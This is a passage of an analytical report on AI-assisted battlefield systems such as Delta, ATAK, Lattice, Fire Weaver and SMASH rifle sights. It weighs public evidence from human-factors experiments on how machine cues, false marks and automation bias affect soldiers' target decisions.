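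Andreasen contrasts Delta with the usual American process, in which a report passes through an intelligence section and a headquarters before an order comes back. Each handoff takes time, and the vehicle may reach cover before the order arrives. This is a good argument for the shared map, though a timed comparison of the two processes would be better evidence.

The official figures mostly measure activity. The ministry reports 200,218 confirmed drone strikes in June 2026, up from 105,798 in January. But Ukraine rewards units for strikes recorded in Delta, and the rise could reflect more drones, better recording or a better picture of the battlefield. The strike count doesn't show how often a mark was wrong. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* reports from October 2025 that Delta's AI detected equipment in an average of 2.2 seconds, with 70 percent accuracy "for unique units". A single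 accuracy figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so it can't be used as the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

Other armies want to use Delta. Mukhina (2026), in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*, reports that Germany will adapt the system but won't get Ukraine's combat data, so it may need other images to train and test recognition software. Allison (2026), in *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*, quotes the chief technology officer of the team that builds Delta as saying that countries are on a waiting list for it. He expected the first foreign users to test the system before relying on it in operations.

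*Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit* (Haladei, 2025) reports that Ukraine has ordered its forces to use Delta at all levels. However, the operator that Andreasen describes sits in front of a wall of video. A rifleman in a trench is more likely to benefit indirectly, when someone watching the video warns him.

### The Tactical Assault Kit on a soldier's phone

American soldiers share a map through a phone app called the Android Tactical Assault Kit (ATAK). It shows friendly and enemy locations and lets soldiers send messages and request artillery or air support, according to Defense Media Network's *DARPA at the Tactical Edge*. *Tactical Assault Kit (TAK)*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that develops the software, also lists live video, navigation and image sharing. The Army issues the software to leaders on foot, from team leader upwards, as part of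 a set called Nett Warrior, according to PEO 360 Portfolio's *Nett Warrior (NW)*.

ATAK displays reports well but does not fuse them on its own. If two soldiers each mark the same man, the map can show two men until someone, or added software, merges the marks.

The most careful public test of a phone map for foot soldiers dates from 2014 and used earlier software and radios. *Nett Warrior*, by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), reports that for infantry on foot the system was effective at platoon level but not at company level, because too few position messages got through the company's radios for the commander to see where all his units were. The equipment was reliable, with a 90 percent chance of running for 24 hours without an essential failure. Keeping it charged was a heavy burden, since one light infantry company needed four or five generators and three or four soldiers to tend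 them for 12 to 15 hours a day.

The Army has since replaced much of that equipment, but CSIS reports that Army units it interviewed in 2026 were still struggling with "ill-fitting" versions of the ATAK software.

### Anduril's Lattice

Anduril's Lattice software automates more of the combining. It connects sensors, vehicles, weapons, command posts and soldiers' devices to a common store of data. Its functions in defence against drones include fusing data from several sensors, according to Munoz in *US Army, Anduril reach deal on IBCS Maneuver programme*. The article also reports a prototype that links Lattice to soldiers' night-vision goggles.

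In June 2026 the Army chose Lattice, together with software from the data company Palantir, as the common data layer for its new command network. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports a plan to equip all 11 divisions within five years, though the Army secretary wants to do it in two or three. MilitaryLeak's *How Team Anduril and US Army Took Lattice Across the 4th Infantry* (2026), which gives the company's side, says the number of soldiers' devices on the network grew from about 10 to more than 2,500 between two exercises that spring. That is progress in connecting soldiers, but the device count does not show how accurate the picture on those devices was.

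Soldiers' own comments come from a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert in July. In DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), troops at the front found the live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful, but complained of overheated hardware, missing data and fairly frequent connection problems. Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that tablets showed friendly forces, vehicles and buildings in real time, and that soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use the tablets.

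The U.S. Army states that the network lets soldiers attack more targets in less time, but gives no figures. It has also trained AI models to nominate targets from sensor data during the division's exercises, and according to Heininger the commander reviews each nomination and decides whether to fire. A count of the nominations commanders rejected, with their reasons, would be useful. Less encouragingly for infantry, DefenseScoop quotes the official in charge of the programme as saying that it is easier to provide data and applications at higher headquarters than to provide the radios and small computers that lower units need.

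A common data layer can also spread a false report quickly if an intruder gets in. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) describes an Army memo on "fundamental security" problems in the early prototype. Axios reports that by July 2026 the Army was scanning each application before use, and its monitoring tools had automatically isolated one that behaved oddly.

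### Rafael's Fire Weaver

The Israeli company Rafael built Fire Weaver to show the shared picture in a weapon sight. Munoz's *US Army assesses AI-enabled sensor-to-shooter system* describes software that merges sensor data with existing command systems and marks possible targets, enemy positions, friendly forces and civilian locations. Soldiers see the marks through their rifle scopes or a device like a laser rangefinder. Rafael says Fire Weaver works without GPS.

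Marking civilians on the map is valuable because it gives the soldier a reason not to fire. It is also unusually sensitive to delay, since a family that leaves a marked house loses the mark's protection until someone updates it. A platoon of American soldiers used the system in a 2021 Army experiment. The published account comes from the company and gives no measurements of speed, position error or wrong identifications.

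### Jamming, slow links and a soldier's own signals

When a jammer cuts the radio links, the shared map stops changing, which can look like a quiet spell. At Ivy Mass, the 4th Infantry Division's exercise in spring 2026, the opposing force had a dozen high-powered jammers and got better results by weakening the links than by cutting them. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces*, soldiers who still had some connection blamed their equipment and spent their time repairing it, and did not switch on the sensors that would have revealed the jamming.

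Partial jamming is especially bad for a map of moving people because some symbols keep moving while others freeze. When a symbol freezes, the squad leader can't tell whether the soldier has stopped moving or the signal has been lost. Showing the age of each report on the display would help. The Army is also developing software to distinguish jamming from ordinary faults.

*Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes a device at the same exercise that simulated jamming inside the cables of the division's vehicles without transmitting anything. Soldiers had to switch to backup communications, and their reports of overcoming interference rose from the usual two or three per exercise to hundreds. They clearly got a lot of practice, but the number of reports doesn't measure how much of the shared picture they still had.

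A slow link limits what soldiers can share even without a jammer. A report with a position, time, label and probability fits into about 200 bytes, which takes less than a fifth of a second to send at 10 kilobits per second. The image patches that Venkat and Anjali's drone would send for a second check come to 154 kilobytes per frame, which would take about two minutes at the same rate.

Any transmission can also reveal the sender's position. McGovern (2025), in *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield*, writes that Russian direction-finding equipment has located Ukrainian drone control stations for artillery to attack. His article is about armoured and cavalry units, whose position-sharing sets transmit continuously while they are on. He suggests switching the sets on only during scheduled reporting periods, but notes that leaving them on makes friendly fire less likely. A soldier on foot who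 transmits every ten minutes instead of every 30 seconds is much harder to find, but the blue symbol marking him on the map may be more than 800 metres from where he is.

McGovern concludes that radio silence suits defence better than attack, because defending units move less and so need fewer position updates. At Ivy Mass, the opposing commander moved the posts that transmitted most as far back as he could. A squad clearing a village can't do that, though this is when soldiers most need to know who is in the next house. Units can move without live maps if they prepare well. In a 1988 exercise in Germany, an American division moved 4,534 vehicles more than 150 kilometres in 42 hours under radio silence. It had rehearsed the move and posted military police and staff teams at the halts along three fixed routes.

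## How machine cues change what soldiers notice and decide

An up-to-date mark in the right place may still not change what a soldier decides. She may have seen the man already, or she may ignore the mark because the last three were wrong. A false mark does little harm unless she fails to check it, in which case it may get someone killed. Since at least 1980, psychologists have studied how people use such cues, and their experiments are the best public evidence on whether marks in a soldier's view improve her decisions.

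### Seeing better or saying "target" more often

Suppose a soldier without cues correctly identifies 80 percent of armed people and wrongly calls 20 percent of unarmed people armed. With a new headset, he identifies 91 percent of armed people. He may now be better at telling armed from unarmed people, or he may only be saying "armed" more often.

Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, describe its two measures. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well someone tells targets from other things. Response bias, written c, is how willing they are to say "target", and a negative value means more willing. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

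d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 20 percent becomes −0.84.

| | Armed people called armed | Unarmed people called armed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Cues that raise sensitivity | 91% | 9% | 2.7 | 0 |
| Cues that only raise willingness | 91% | 37% | 1.7 | −0.5 |

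The last two rows would score the same on a test that counted only hits. If 10 of 1,000 people were armed, the soldier in the last row would find about one more armed person with cues than without them, but would also wrongly call about 165 more unarmed people armed.

It can still make sense for a soldier to change how willing he is to call someone armed if the change depends on the software's mark. Suppose the software marks 80 percent of armed people and 10 percent of unarmed ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the soldier's. He lowers c to −0.5 for marked people and raises it to 0.5 for unmarked ones. His eyesight hasn't changed, but he now identifies 85 percent of the armed people and wrongly calls 12 percent of the unarmed ones armed. If the software marked half of all people at random, the same adjustments would lead him to identify 77 percent of the armed people and wrongly call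 23 percent of the unarmed ones armed, both worse than with no cues.

### Tunnelling, automation bias and disuse

Attentional tunnelling occurs when a cue holds a person's attention so strongly that they miss unmarked things nearby. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which soldiers searched for enemy targets with cues that were right 85 percent of the time. Correct cues helped the soldiers more when shown as an arrow in a headset than on a hand-held display, but wrong cues also misled them more in the headset. Soldiers with the headset also noticed fewer of the dangerous targets that had no cue.

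Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a soldier might shoot at a farmer because the system wrongly marked him as a threat, or walk past a gunman because it didn't mark him.

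The opposite problem is disuse, in which people who distrust a system ignore its correct cues along with the wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

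### False marks and missing marks

See and colleagues asked 12 volunteers at an American air base to find a Scud missile launcher in radar images taken from an aircraft. Each image contained the launcher, a truck that resembled it and a communications van. The volunteers searched the same 180 images with and without cues. The cues were four boxes that software placed on each image.

Over the whole set, the volunteers found the launcher 79 percent of the time with or without the boxes. But the boxes made them more confident in their answers, especially on ground with scattered pines, where the launcher was hardest to find. Accuracy there was 63 percent without boxes and 62 percent with them, while average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 on a six-point scale.

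The results differed more when the researchers sorted the images by what the boxes had marked.

| Boxes | Launcher found | Time for a correct answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 5.5 s | 4.1 |
| All four on empty ground | 71% | 8.3 s | 3.9 |
| Launcher and similar truck marked | 80% | 5.0 s | 4.7 |
| All three vehicles marked | 88% | 4.2 s | 4.7 |

See and colleagues conclude that people do worse with cues that are all false than with no cues. This is plausible, but the comparison is flawed because it uses different sets of images. The volunteers saw four false boxes only on images where the software had missed every vehicle, and those images may be harder for people too. The figure for no boxes covers all the images. A fair test would compare the same images with and without the false boxes. On open ground, the volunteers found the launcher in every image with four false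 boxes but in only 86 percent of those with all three vehicles marked, which also suggests that the sets differed in more than their boxes. The finding that confidence rose without better accuracy is sounder, because it comes from the same images.

A 1986 radar experiment that they cite, by Jauer and others, tested the effect of the number of false alarms more directly. Operators found 67 percent of targets without cues. With cueing software, they found 93 percent when it gave no false alarms, 90 percent when it gave one per image, and 67 percent when it gave three.

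In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) compared false alarms with misses. They asked 83 students and 57 online workers to click on every tank in computer-drawn grassland, with small tank symbols as cues. One group saw false alarms, with some symbols placed over houses, while the other saw misses, with some tanks left unmarked. The software's reliability varied from 25 to 100 percent, and everyone also searched some scenes without cues.

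Missing symbols never made people perform worse than they did with no cues. As more symbols went missing, people searched longer and found the tanks themselves. With false symbols, even a fairly small share of errors made people miss more tanks than they did with no cues, although every tank had a symbol over it. The group shown false symbols was more than four times as likely to miss a tank as the group with missing symbols, and twice as likely to click on something else. Fewer hits and more false alarms together mean lower sensitivity, so a greater willingness to say "target" can't explain the result. The group shown false symbols also spent less time on each scene as those symbols increased, which Monfort and colleagues interpret as giving up.

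Part of the gap may come from the design. At 25 percent reliability, the first group had 36 tanks to find, while the second had 9 tanks and 27 marked houses. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the second group may have had the harder task. "Reliability" also meant recall for the first group (the share of tanks that had symbols) but precision for the second (the share of symbols that were correct).

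Other experiments only partly support this finding. See and colleagues cite work from the 1990s by Entin and others in which people detected targets better with software than without it, even when its false alarm rate was 40 percent. Participants could ask the software for more information about each mark, which may have helped them reject the false ones, though in one of the experiments decisions took about 25 percent longer. Monfort and colleagues also cite studies that found false alarms and misses about equally harmful. On balance, false alarms seem to be more harmful than misses when people can see the targets themselves, as in the 2018 experiment, where all the tanks stood in the open. The squad leader can't search behind the garden wall, so she can't make up for a missing mark there.

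The evidence on trust is more divided. Warden and colleagues summarise research in which false alarms reduced trust more than misses did. Monfort and colleagues found that the two reduced it about equally, and they cite a study that found more trust in a system prone to false alarms. In their own experiment, the people whose performance suffered most from false symbols trusted the system about as much as the others did. An army therefore can't judge a headset by asking soldiers whether they trust it. The same result is a reason to be cautious about letting soldiers adjust the software's threshold. A soldier who fears missing an enemy may lower it until false marks make him miss more enemies, and he may not notice that he is missing more.

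### Marks in the wrong place

A mark can also refer to a real target but appear beside it. Warden and colleagues use a simple model to explain how much time a well-placed cue saves. A person who checks objects one by one finds the target, on average, halfway through, so

search time without a cue = a + nT/2

search time with a perfect cue = a + T.

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time to check one, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. Estimates from an earlier experiment are about a third of a second for T and 4.6 seconds for a. A perfect cue would cut the search to about 4.9 seconds, from about 9.6 seconds with 30 objects or about 29 seconds with 150. A misplaced cue saves less, because the soldier still has to check everyone near the mark.

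Two Army experiments tested how a cue's accuracy affects soldiers' search for a target. In Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq (2019), *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks*, 18 soldiers turned a simulated thermal sensor to look for one person with a rifle among unarmed people standing in a 60-degree arc. The cue was exact, up to 4 degrees off, or absent. Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, repeated the test with 29 soldiers, errors of 1, 3 and 5 degrees, and people standing from half a metre to 20 metres apart. The table shows the average time that cues saved in the 2024 experiment, compared with no cue.

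| Error of the cue | Close | Intermediate | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 4.3 s | 13.4 s | 18.1 s |
| 3 degrees | 3.9 s | 11.9 s | 13.4 s |
| 5 degrees | 4.2 s | 10.6 s | 12.9 s |

Even the least accurate cues helped at every distance. At the longest distance, soldiers found the armed person and marked him correctly within the 60-second limit in 71 percent of trials without a cue, 95 percent with a cue 5 degrees off and 99 percent with an exact cue. Exact cues and those 1 degree off saved more time when people stood closer together than when they were farther apart, but less accurate cues did not clearly do so.

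The garden-wall box is off by about 5 degrees when the drone misjudges a man's position by 5 metres. An error of that size did little harm here because the search area was a 60-degree arc, and a cue that may be 5 degrees off to either side still narrows that to 10 degrees. In an earlier pilot with a smaller arc, a cue 4 degrees off barely helped at long distances.

The experiments provide less evidence about the danger of shooting the wrong person. Under the 2024 scoring, an answer was correct if it fell within 1.35 degrees of the target, which could include several bystanders when people stood half a metre apart. The 2019 scoring was stricter, and soldiers who answered in time almost never chose the wrong person. But they had up to 90 seconds and could zoom in, and nobody in the scene held anything that resembled a rifle. Soldiers might do much worse if they had two seconds to decide and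 the machine had marked the doorway next to the correct one.

### Following a wrong cue

Warden and colleagues tested cues that sometimes pointed to the wrong object. Each of 56 students saw a picture of a toy-brick object in a headset for five seconds, then looked for that object among 48 around a room. They had an arrow pointing to it, a small map with its position marked, a picture of it that stayed in view, or no cue. The cues were always right for half the students and wrong 17 percent of the time for the other half, whom the researchers had warned about possible errors. When a cue was wrong, it indicated a similar object, the real one was missing, and the correct answer was "not present".

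| | Correct answers, cue right | Correct answers, cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture | 80% | 43% |

When the cue was wrong, students did about as badly with the map as with the arrow. Without any cue, they were right about 65 percent of the time. They took longer to answer when a cue was wrong, so some probably noticed a problem, but with the arrow most still chose the wrong object. Not all of these errors are automation bias, since a student searching alone might also have mistaken the similar object for the missing one. The difference between the results with the arrow and the picture is better evidence of automation bias. The picture let students compare the object in front of them with the one they wanted, though it also made them slower than having no cue.

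With one cue in six wrong, the arrow still produced more correct answers overall than the picture, about 76 percent compared with 74. If accuracy in each kind of trial stayed the same, the arrow would remain more accurate until about 23 percent of cues were wrong. This calculation treats every error as equally bad. If choosing the wrong object means firing at a civilian and missing the right one means a delay, the picture may be the better choice even when far fewer cues are wrong.

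### Deciding whether to shoot

In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony and colleagues tested 40 soldiers in the simulated checkpoint described earlier. Participants had to decide from an approaching soldier's camouflage whether to shoot him or let him pass. The friendly and enemy patterns were sometimes blended, which made them harder to tell apart. Participants also had to report any civilian in a nearby window. They did both tasks with a yellow box around the approaching soldier, a soft yellow glow around him, or no cue. To imitate imperfect software, the simulation also marked three or four civilians at a time.

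The cues had almost no effect on accuracy. Soldiers misjudged 6.6 percent of the pure patterns and half of the most evenly blended ones, with no clear difference between box, glow and no cue. The cues did not help them spot the approaching soldier sooner either. With the box, they decided when he was 25 metres away on average, against about 27 or 28 metres in the other two conditions. In all conditions they leaned towards "enemy", giving that answer for 85 percent of enemies and 31 percent of friendly soldiers. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 and a response bias (c) of about −0.3.

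The experiment found little sign of tunnelling, since participants reported 87.5 percent of the civilians in the windows. However, the civilians kept moving, appeared in most trials and were always in one of the same four windows, so participants could easily anticipate them. The approaching soldier also had only four starting points. A cue can't reduce searching much when people already know where to look, and these cues gave no information about which side the soldier was on.

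In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 81 Australian trainee officers watched 20-second filmed clips and controlled a simulated remote weapon with a mouse. In each clip, someone approached friendly troops with a rifle or a camera, or with a gun or a phone. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those from recognition software, either correct or wrong, and others had none.

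Neither the correct nor the wrong labels detectably changed the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. This doesn't contradict the result for the students who followed the wrong arrow. A viewer can immediately check a label beside a visible rifle, but an arrow replaces a long search, and the students had to compare what they found with a fading memory. If this explanation is right, soldiers will rely most on cues they can't easily check, such as the box over the garden wall, and a wrong cue is most dangerous in those cases.

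In the newest experiment with future officers, run in May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets were less prone to follow or reject the algorithm too readily. Their training may be the reason, but people who choose and get into West Point may differ from the public in other ways. Another limitation is that the experiment was an online survey that took about 12 minutes and earned the cadets a few bonus points on their course.

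### What the simulations leave out

In most of these experiments, targets appear far more often than they would on patrol. Graybeal and colleagues put exactly one armed person in every scene, and the checkpoint soldier appeared in every trial. On patrol, a soldier may see hundreds of false marks before the first correct one. Gardony and colleagues note that conspicuous computer marks can lead doctors reading medical images to stop searching too early, especially when disease is rare. A test with a target in every scene would not reveal that problem.

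The participants were not under fire, and most had slept. Graybeal and colleagues warn that time pressure might make people rely more on cues. In a later version of the checkpoint experiment, Gardony and colleagues awarded points, started the approaching soldier closer on some trials and added a small chance that an enemy would shoot first. The average decision time fell from 15.7 seconds to 3.3. Errors on the pure patterns rose from 6.6 percent to about 27 percent, and soldiers now leaned towards "friendly", answering "enemy" in about 43 percent of trials, down from 58. The two experiments used different soldiers and differed in several ways at once, so the points alone may not explain the change. But if a game can shift both speed and bias this much, laboratory error rates are a poor guide to error rates in combat.

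The samples are also small for studying rare mistakes. Students in the less reliable group saw only two wrong arrows each, or 56 in all. That was enough to show a drop from 89 to 13 percent, but not to show whether better training had reduced wrong shots from, say, one in 100 to one in 200.

### Which remedies work

Reducing false marks has the most support, from the 1986 radar experiment and from Monfort and colleagues. Monfort and colleagues also suggest marking only nearby targets if the software is too unreliable at long range, and telling soldiers to search the distance themselves. Reducing false marks also means the software misses more targets, which matters most when those targets are hidden from the soldier.

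Softer marks have worked less well in tests with soldiers than in tests with still images. A faint glow is meant to draw the eye without holding it, and its strength could show how sure the software is. In the 2022 checkpoint experiment, the glow did not improve accuracy, and soldiers rated it more frustrating than no cue, 45 points compared with 36. Some reported eye discomfort, perhaps because the simulated glow flickered. When the civilian appeared while participants were looking at the approaching soldier, they reported him 81 percent of the time with the glow, compared with 90 percent when his appearance did not depend on where they were looking. A steadier glow might do better, and the experiment did not vary the glow's strength with the software's confidence.

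In the later version, Gardony and colleagues tested two ways of displaying uncertainty. A bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed soldiers how likely the man was to be an enemy. The simulated estimate changed ten times a second and became steadier and more accurate as he approached. Neither display clearly improved the accuracy of the 29 soldiers in the analysis.

The displays may even have made soldiers less careful about distant targets. Among men in pure patterns who started far away, 18 percent of those whom soldiers called enemies were actually friendly when the display showed only a box, compared with 33 percent when it showed the dots. The margins of error are wide and overlap, and a programming error delayed responses to the distant men by about a second. Still, the pattern is worrying because soldiers seem to have relied on the estimate most at long range, where it was least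 accurate. More encouragingly, both papers cite work on medical images in which showing the software's confidence reduced tunnelling.

Showing the soldier the image the software classified is more promising, judging by the students who had a picture in view. The squad leader would see a small thermal image from the drone beside the word "person". Together they would take longer to read and need more radio capacity than the label alone, and the toy-brick experiment is only indirect evidence that the image would help her.

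Another option is to cue people only when they have overlooked something. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) reports that cues based on live eye tracking improved the performance of people acting as mission commanders in a simulated drone control room. In a follow-up, *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026), cues that used more than one sense worked better than visual cues alone, but noticing events faster did not lead to faster decisions. The participants had military training but were not commanders, and they sat at screens, whereas an infantry headset would have to track a soldier's eyes while she ran.

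There is little direct evidence on whether training with faulty cues helps soldiers cope with them. Monfort et al. and Graybeal et al. let everyone practise with unreliable cues before the test, so they had no untrained group for comparison. The practice did not prevent the harm from false symbols, and a warning did not stop the students from following wrong arrows. An army could run a direct test fairly cheaply by giving half of a company practice in which the software sometimes marks the wrong person, giving the other half the same hours with perfect cues, and then testing both with faulty ones. It would need to count hits and false alarms separately, because training that only made soldiers reluctant to say "target" would also reduce wrong shots.

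## Rifle sights that track a target and time the shot

A soldier who receives a cue must still aim and fire unaided. Fire-control equipment calculates where to aim a weapon, and sometimes when to fire it, to hit the target. Tanks have carried such equipment for decades, and several armies now fit a small version to infantry rifles. The main example is the SMASH family of sights, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter. Armies are buying these sights mostly to shoot down small drones.

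### Why small drones are hard to hit

Suppose a drone 30 centimetres wide crosses in front of a soldier at 15 metres per second, 100 metres away. A rifle bullet takes about 0.12 seconds to cover that distance. In that time the drone moves

lead = speed × flight time = 15 × 0.12 = 1.8 metres.

The soldier has to aim six drone-widths ahead of the drone. He also has to judge its speed to within about 1.25 metres per second, because a larger error puts the bullet more than 15 centimetres from the drone's centre. At 200 metres the flight time is about 0.26 seconds, so the lead grows to 3.9 metres and the margin for error in speed shrinks to about 0.6 metres per second.

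A soldier could hold the rifle still and wait for the drone to reach the right spot, but the drone passes any one point in 0.02 seconds, and few people can time a trigger pull that closely. He does not have to aim ahead of a drone flying straight at him, but at 25 metres per second it covers the last 100 metres in four seconds.

### How SMASH works

SMASH acts as an ordinary red-dot sight until the soldier switches to its fire control, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines to field new smart scope to help shoot down small drones*. A camera then sends images to a small computer. The software finds a target in the field of view and draws a box around it, according to a British Army press release quoted in *Drone Sharpshooters* (2023). The soldier presses a button to lock on, and the software tracks the target from frame to frame and predicts where it will be when a bullet could reach it.

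When the soldier pulls the trigger, the rifle may not fire immediately. The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that the sight displays a firing window, and the soldier moves the rifle to bring its aim into that window. The sight releases the shot when the aim and the window match. Savage calls this "ballistically calculated coincident shot release" in *British Army to receive new C-UAS capability*. In the example above, the computer holds the shot until the barrel points 1.8 metres ahead of the drone. A tired soldier's muzzle wanders, but if it keeps passing through the right spot, the computer can time the shot more consistently than the soldier can.

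The US Army's XM157 sight, which Vortex Optics makes for the Army's new squad rifle and machine gun, measures the distance to the target with a laser and adjusts the aiming point for the bullet's drop, but the soldier decides when to fire. The adjustment matters most at long range. A bullet drops about 2 metres in the 0.65 seconds it takes to reach a man 500 metres away, but only 7 centimetres if it reaches a drone in 0.12 seconds. When the drone is flying across the soldier's line of fire, the main difficulty is judging how far ahead of it to aim.

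| Task | Red-dot sight | XM157 | SMASH, locked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier |
| Following it | Soldier | Soldier | Computer |
| Correcting the aiming point | Soldier | Computer, for distance | Computer, for the predicted path |
| Pointing the rifle | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier |
| Timing the shot | Soldier | Soldier | Computer, once the soldier pulls the trigger |

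The soldier using SMASH still has to judge whether the target is hostile, whether to shoot it, and what else the bullet might hit. In *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones*, Schogol (2026) quotes Smart Shooter executive Scott Thompson as saying that the user identifies the target independently or with guidance from a detection system. The newer SMASH 2000LE can connect to outside sensors, so a radar or another soldier's detector could direct her to a drone. If she has only seconds to check, a false cue could lead her to lock on to a friendly drone.

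With the rifle version of the sight, a soldier has to choose the target, point the rifle and pull the trigger, and can also unlock the sight to fire at will. An Army photo caption in *U.S. Army tests C-UAS equipment in tactical scenarios during Project Flytrap* (Magana, 2025) describes the sight as having functions that "fire automatically at its targets", which is misleading for this version.

### Why a hit is never guaranteed

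Fox News' *U.S. Army deploys cutting-edge $13M smart rifle scopes* (2025) reported that the system "only fires when a hit is guaranteed". The article drew on Army Recognition's *U.S. Army integrates SMASH smart fire control system on M4A1 rifle* (2025), which said the rifle fires only when a direct hit is "assured". Ynetnews used the same word in 2026. Buyers have been more careful. DE&S, the British defence ministry's procurement agency, promises "a high probability of a hit".

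One reason for the caution is that a rifle's shots scatter around the aiming point. Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of 3 centimetres at 100 metres, roughly what an ordinary service rifle might manage, and the drone is 30 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres high. Even with perfect aim and timing, a single shot would hit about 90 percent of the time at 100 metres and 59 percent at 200. A real drone is harder to hit than this solid rectangle because much of the area within its outline is gaps between the arms.

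The drone can also change course while the bullet is in the air. If it swerves at twice the acceleration of gravity just as the bullet leaves the barrel, it will be about 14 centimetres from the predicted spot after 0.12 seconds, and the bullet may still clip its edge. After 0.26 seconds it will be 68 centimetres away. Better software can improve the prediction, but it cannot predict with certainty what the drone's pilot will do next.

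### Errors in tracking and timing

The lock follows a pattern in the image, so if two drones cross or a bird flies past, the software may start tracking the wrong object, much as fusion software can swap the tracks of two people. Crowded skies make this more likely. At a 2026 exercise in Lithuania, each side flew tens of small drones, and the American squadron commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jason Kruck, said the air picture could quickly become overwhelming (transcript in Wright, 2026, *FlyTrap 5.0*).

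The software may also lose the target behind a tree or against a cluttered background. Shir Ahuvia, Smart Shooter's head of product, told The Jerusalem Post that drones often fly slowly while gathering intelligence and then accelerate sharply to attack. The company had upgraded its software several times because newer drones move differently from the balloons and kites it first worked on. It records images of each new threat and adapts the software to them. This is a sensible way to handle distribution shift, but it only starts after someone has encountered the new drone. A soldier whose sight has lost the lock must notice, then lock on again or switch to firing by hand, all within the drone's last few seconds of flight.

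Shot timing adds a smaller delay between the soldier's decision and the shot. This rarely matters against a drone. But a human target may drop his weapon or raise his hands while the computer waits for the rifle to line up with the target, or a child may run into the line of fire. The soldier can presumably stop the shot by letting go of the trigger, but even a simple reaction takes about a quarter of a second, and she doesn't know exactly when the rifle will fire. An ordinary trigger carries some of this risk too, but it lets her choose the moment of the shot herself.

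The soldier must also watch what lies beyond the target. The computer times the shot to hit the drone, but a bullet that misses a drone flying low over a village may hit a house behind it.

### What the trials show

Smart Shooter's best published results come from Dutch army trials. DroneDJ's *Dutch Army takes down drones with the Smart Shooter system* (2020) reports the company's claim that soldiers in a first trial that year brought down every drone with one shot each. Shephard Media's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials* describes a second trial in Austria, held over two days in harsh weather at ranges of up to 200 metres. The company said soldiers hit all 67 drones, hovering or moving, with up to three locked shots each.

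That is a strong result, but it doesn't mean that nearly every shot hit. With no failures in 67 attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.4 percent for a group of three shots. If s is the chance that one shot hits and the shots are independent, then

(1 − s)³ = 0.044, so s ≈ 0.65.

The result is therefore consistent with a single locked shot missing about one time in three. It also doesn't include how long each lock took or how many of the drones were hovering and so were much easier to hit.

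DroneDJ also reports a company claim that SMASH improves first-shot accuracy against moving targets at 100 metres by about 60 percent for experienced shooters and 80 percent for trainees, compared with a red-dot sight. A red-dot sight is the right baseline, but the claim is hard to use without the hit rates for that sight. If an experienced shooter hits 25 percent of targets with a red dot, a 60 percent improvement could mean 40 percent with SMASH, or 85 percent if the company meant percentage points.

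No independent hit rate for SMASH appears to be public. The most likely source of one is Project Flytrap, a series of American and allied exercises in Europe that test defences against drones. In the 2025 series, soldiers used about a dozen drone models, including some controlled by fibre-optic cable. Riflemen formed one layer of the defence, alongside armoured vehicles and soldiers wearing radio detectors and jammers. Collins (2025), in *V Corps leaders share lessons learned on counter-UAS training from Project Flytrap*, quotes the American regiment's commander as saying there was "no one system or one solution".

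The exercise in Lithuania was more demanding. A US rifle company fought British paratroopers through snow, sleet and gusts of more than 30 miles an hour, and Kruck wanted to know how equipment that works for an hour in a demonstration performs after 36 hours. When two reporters asked him how many drones the soldiers had shot down, he said analysts were still collecting the data and nothing was verified. Even the final count may be a poor measure of the sight, because soldiers in a mock battle can't fire live rounds over one another's heads, and umpires presumably decided many of the kills.

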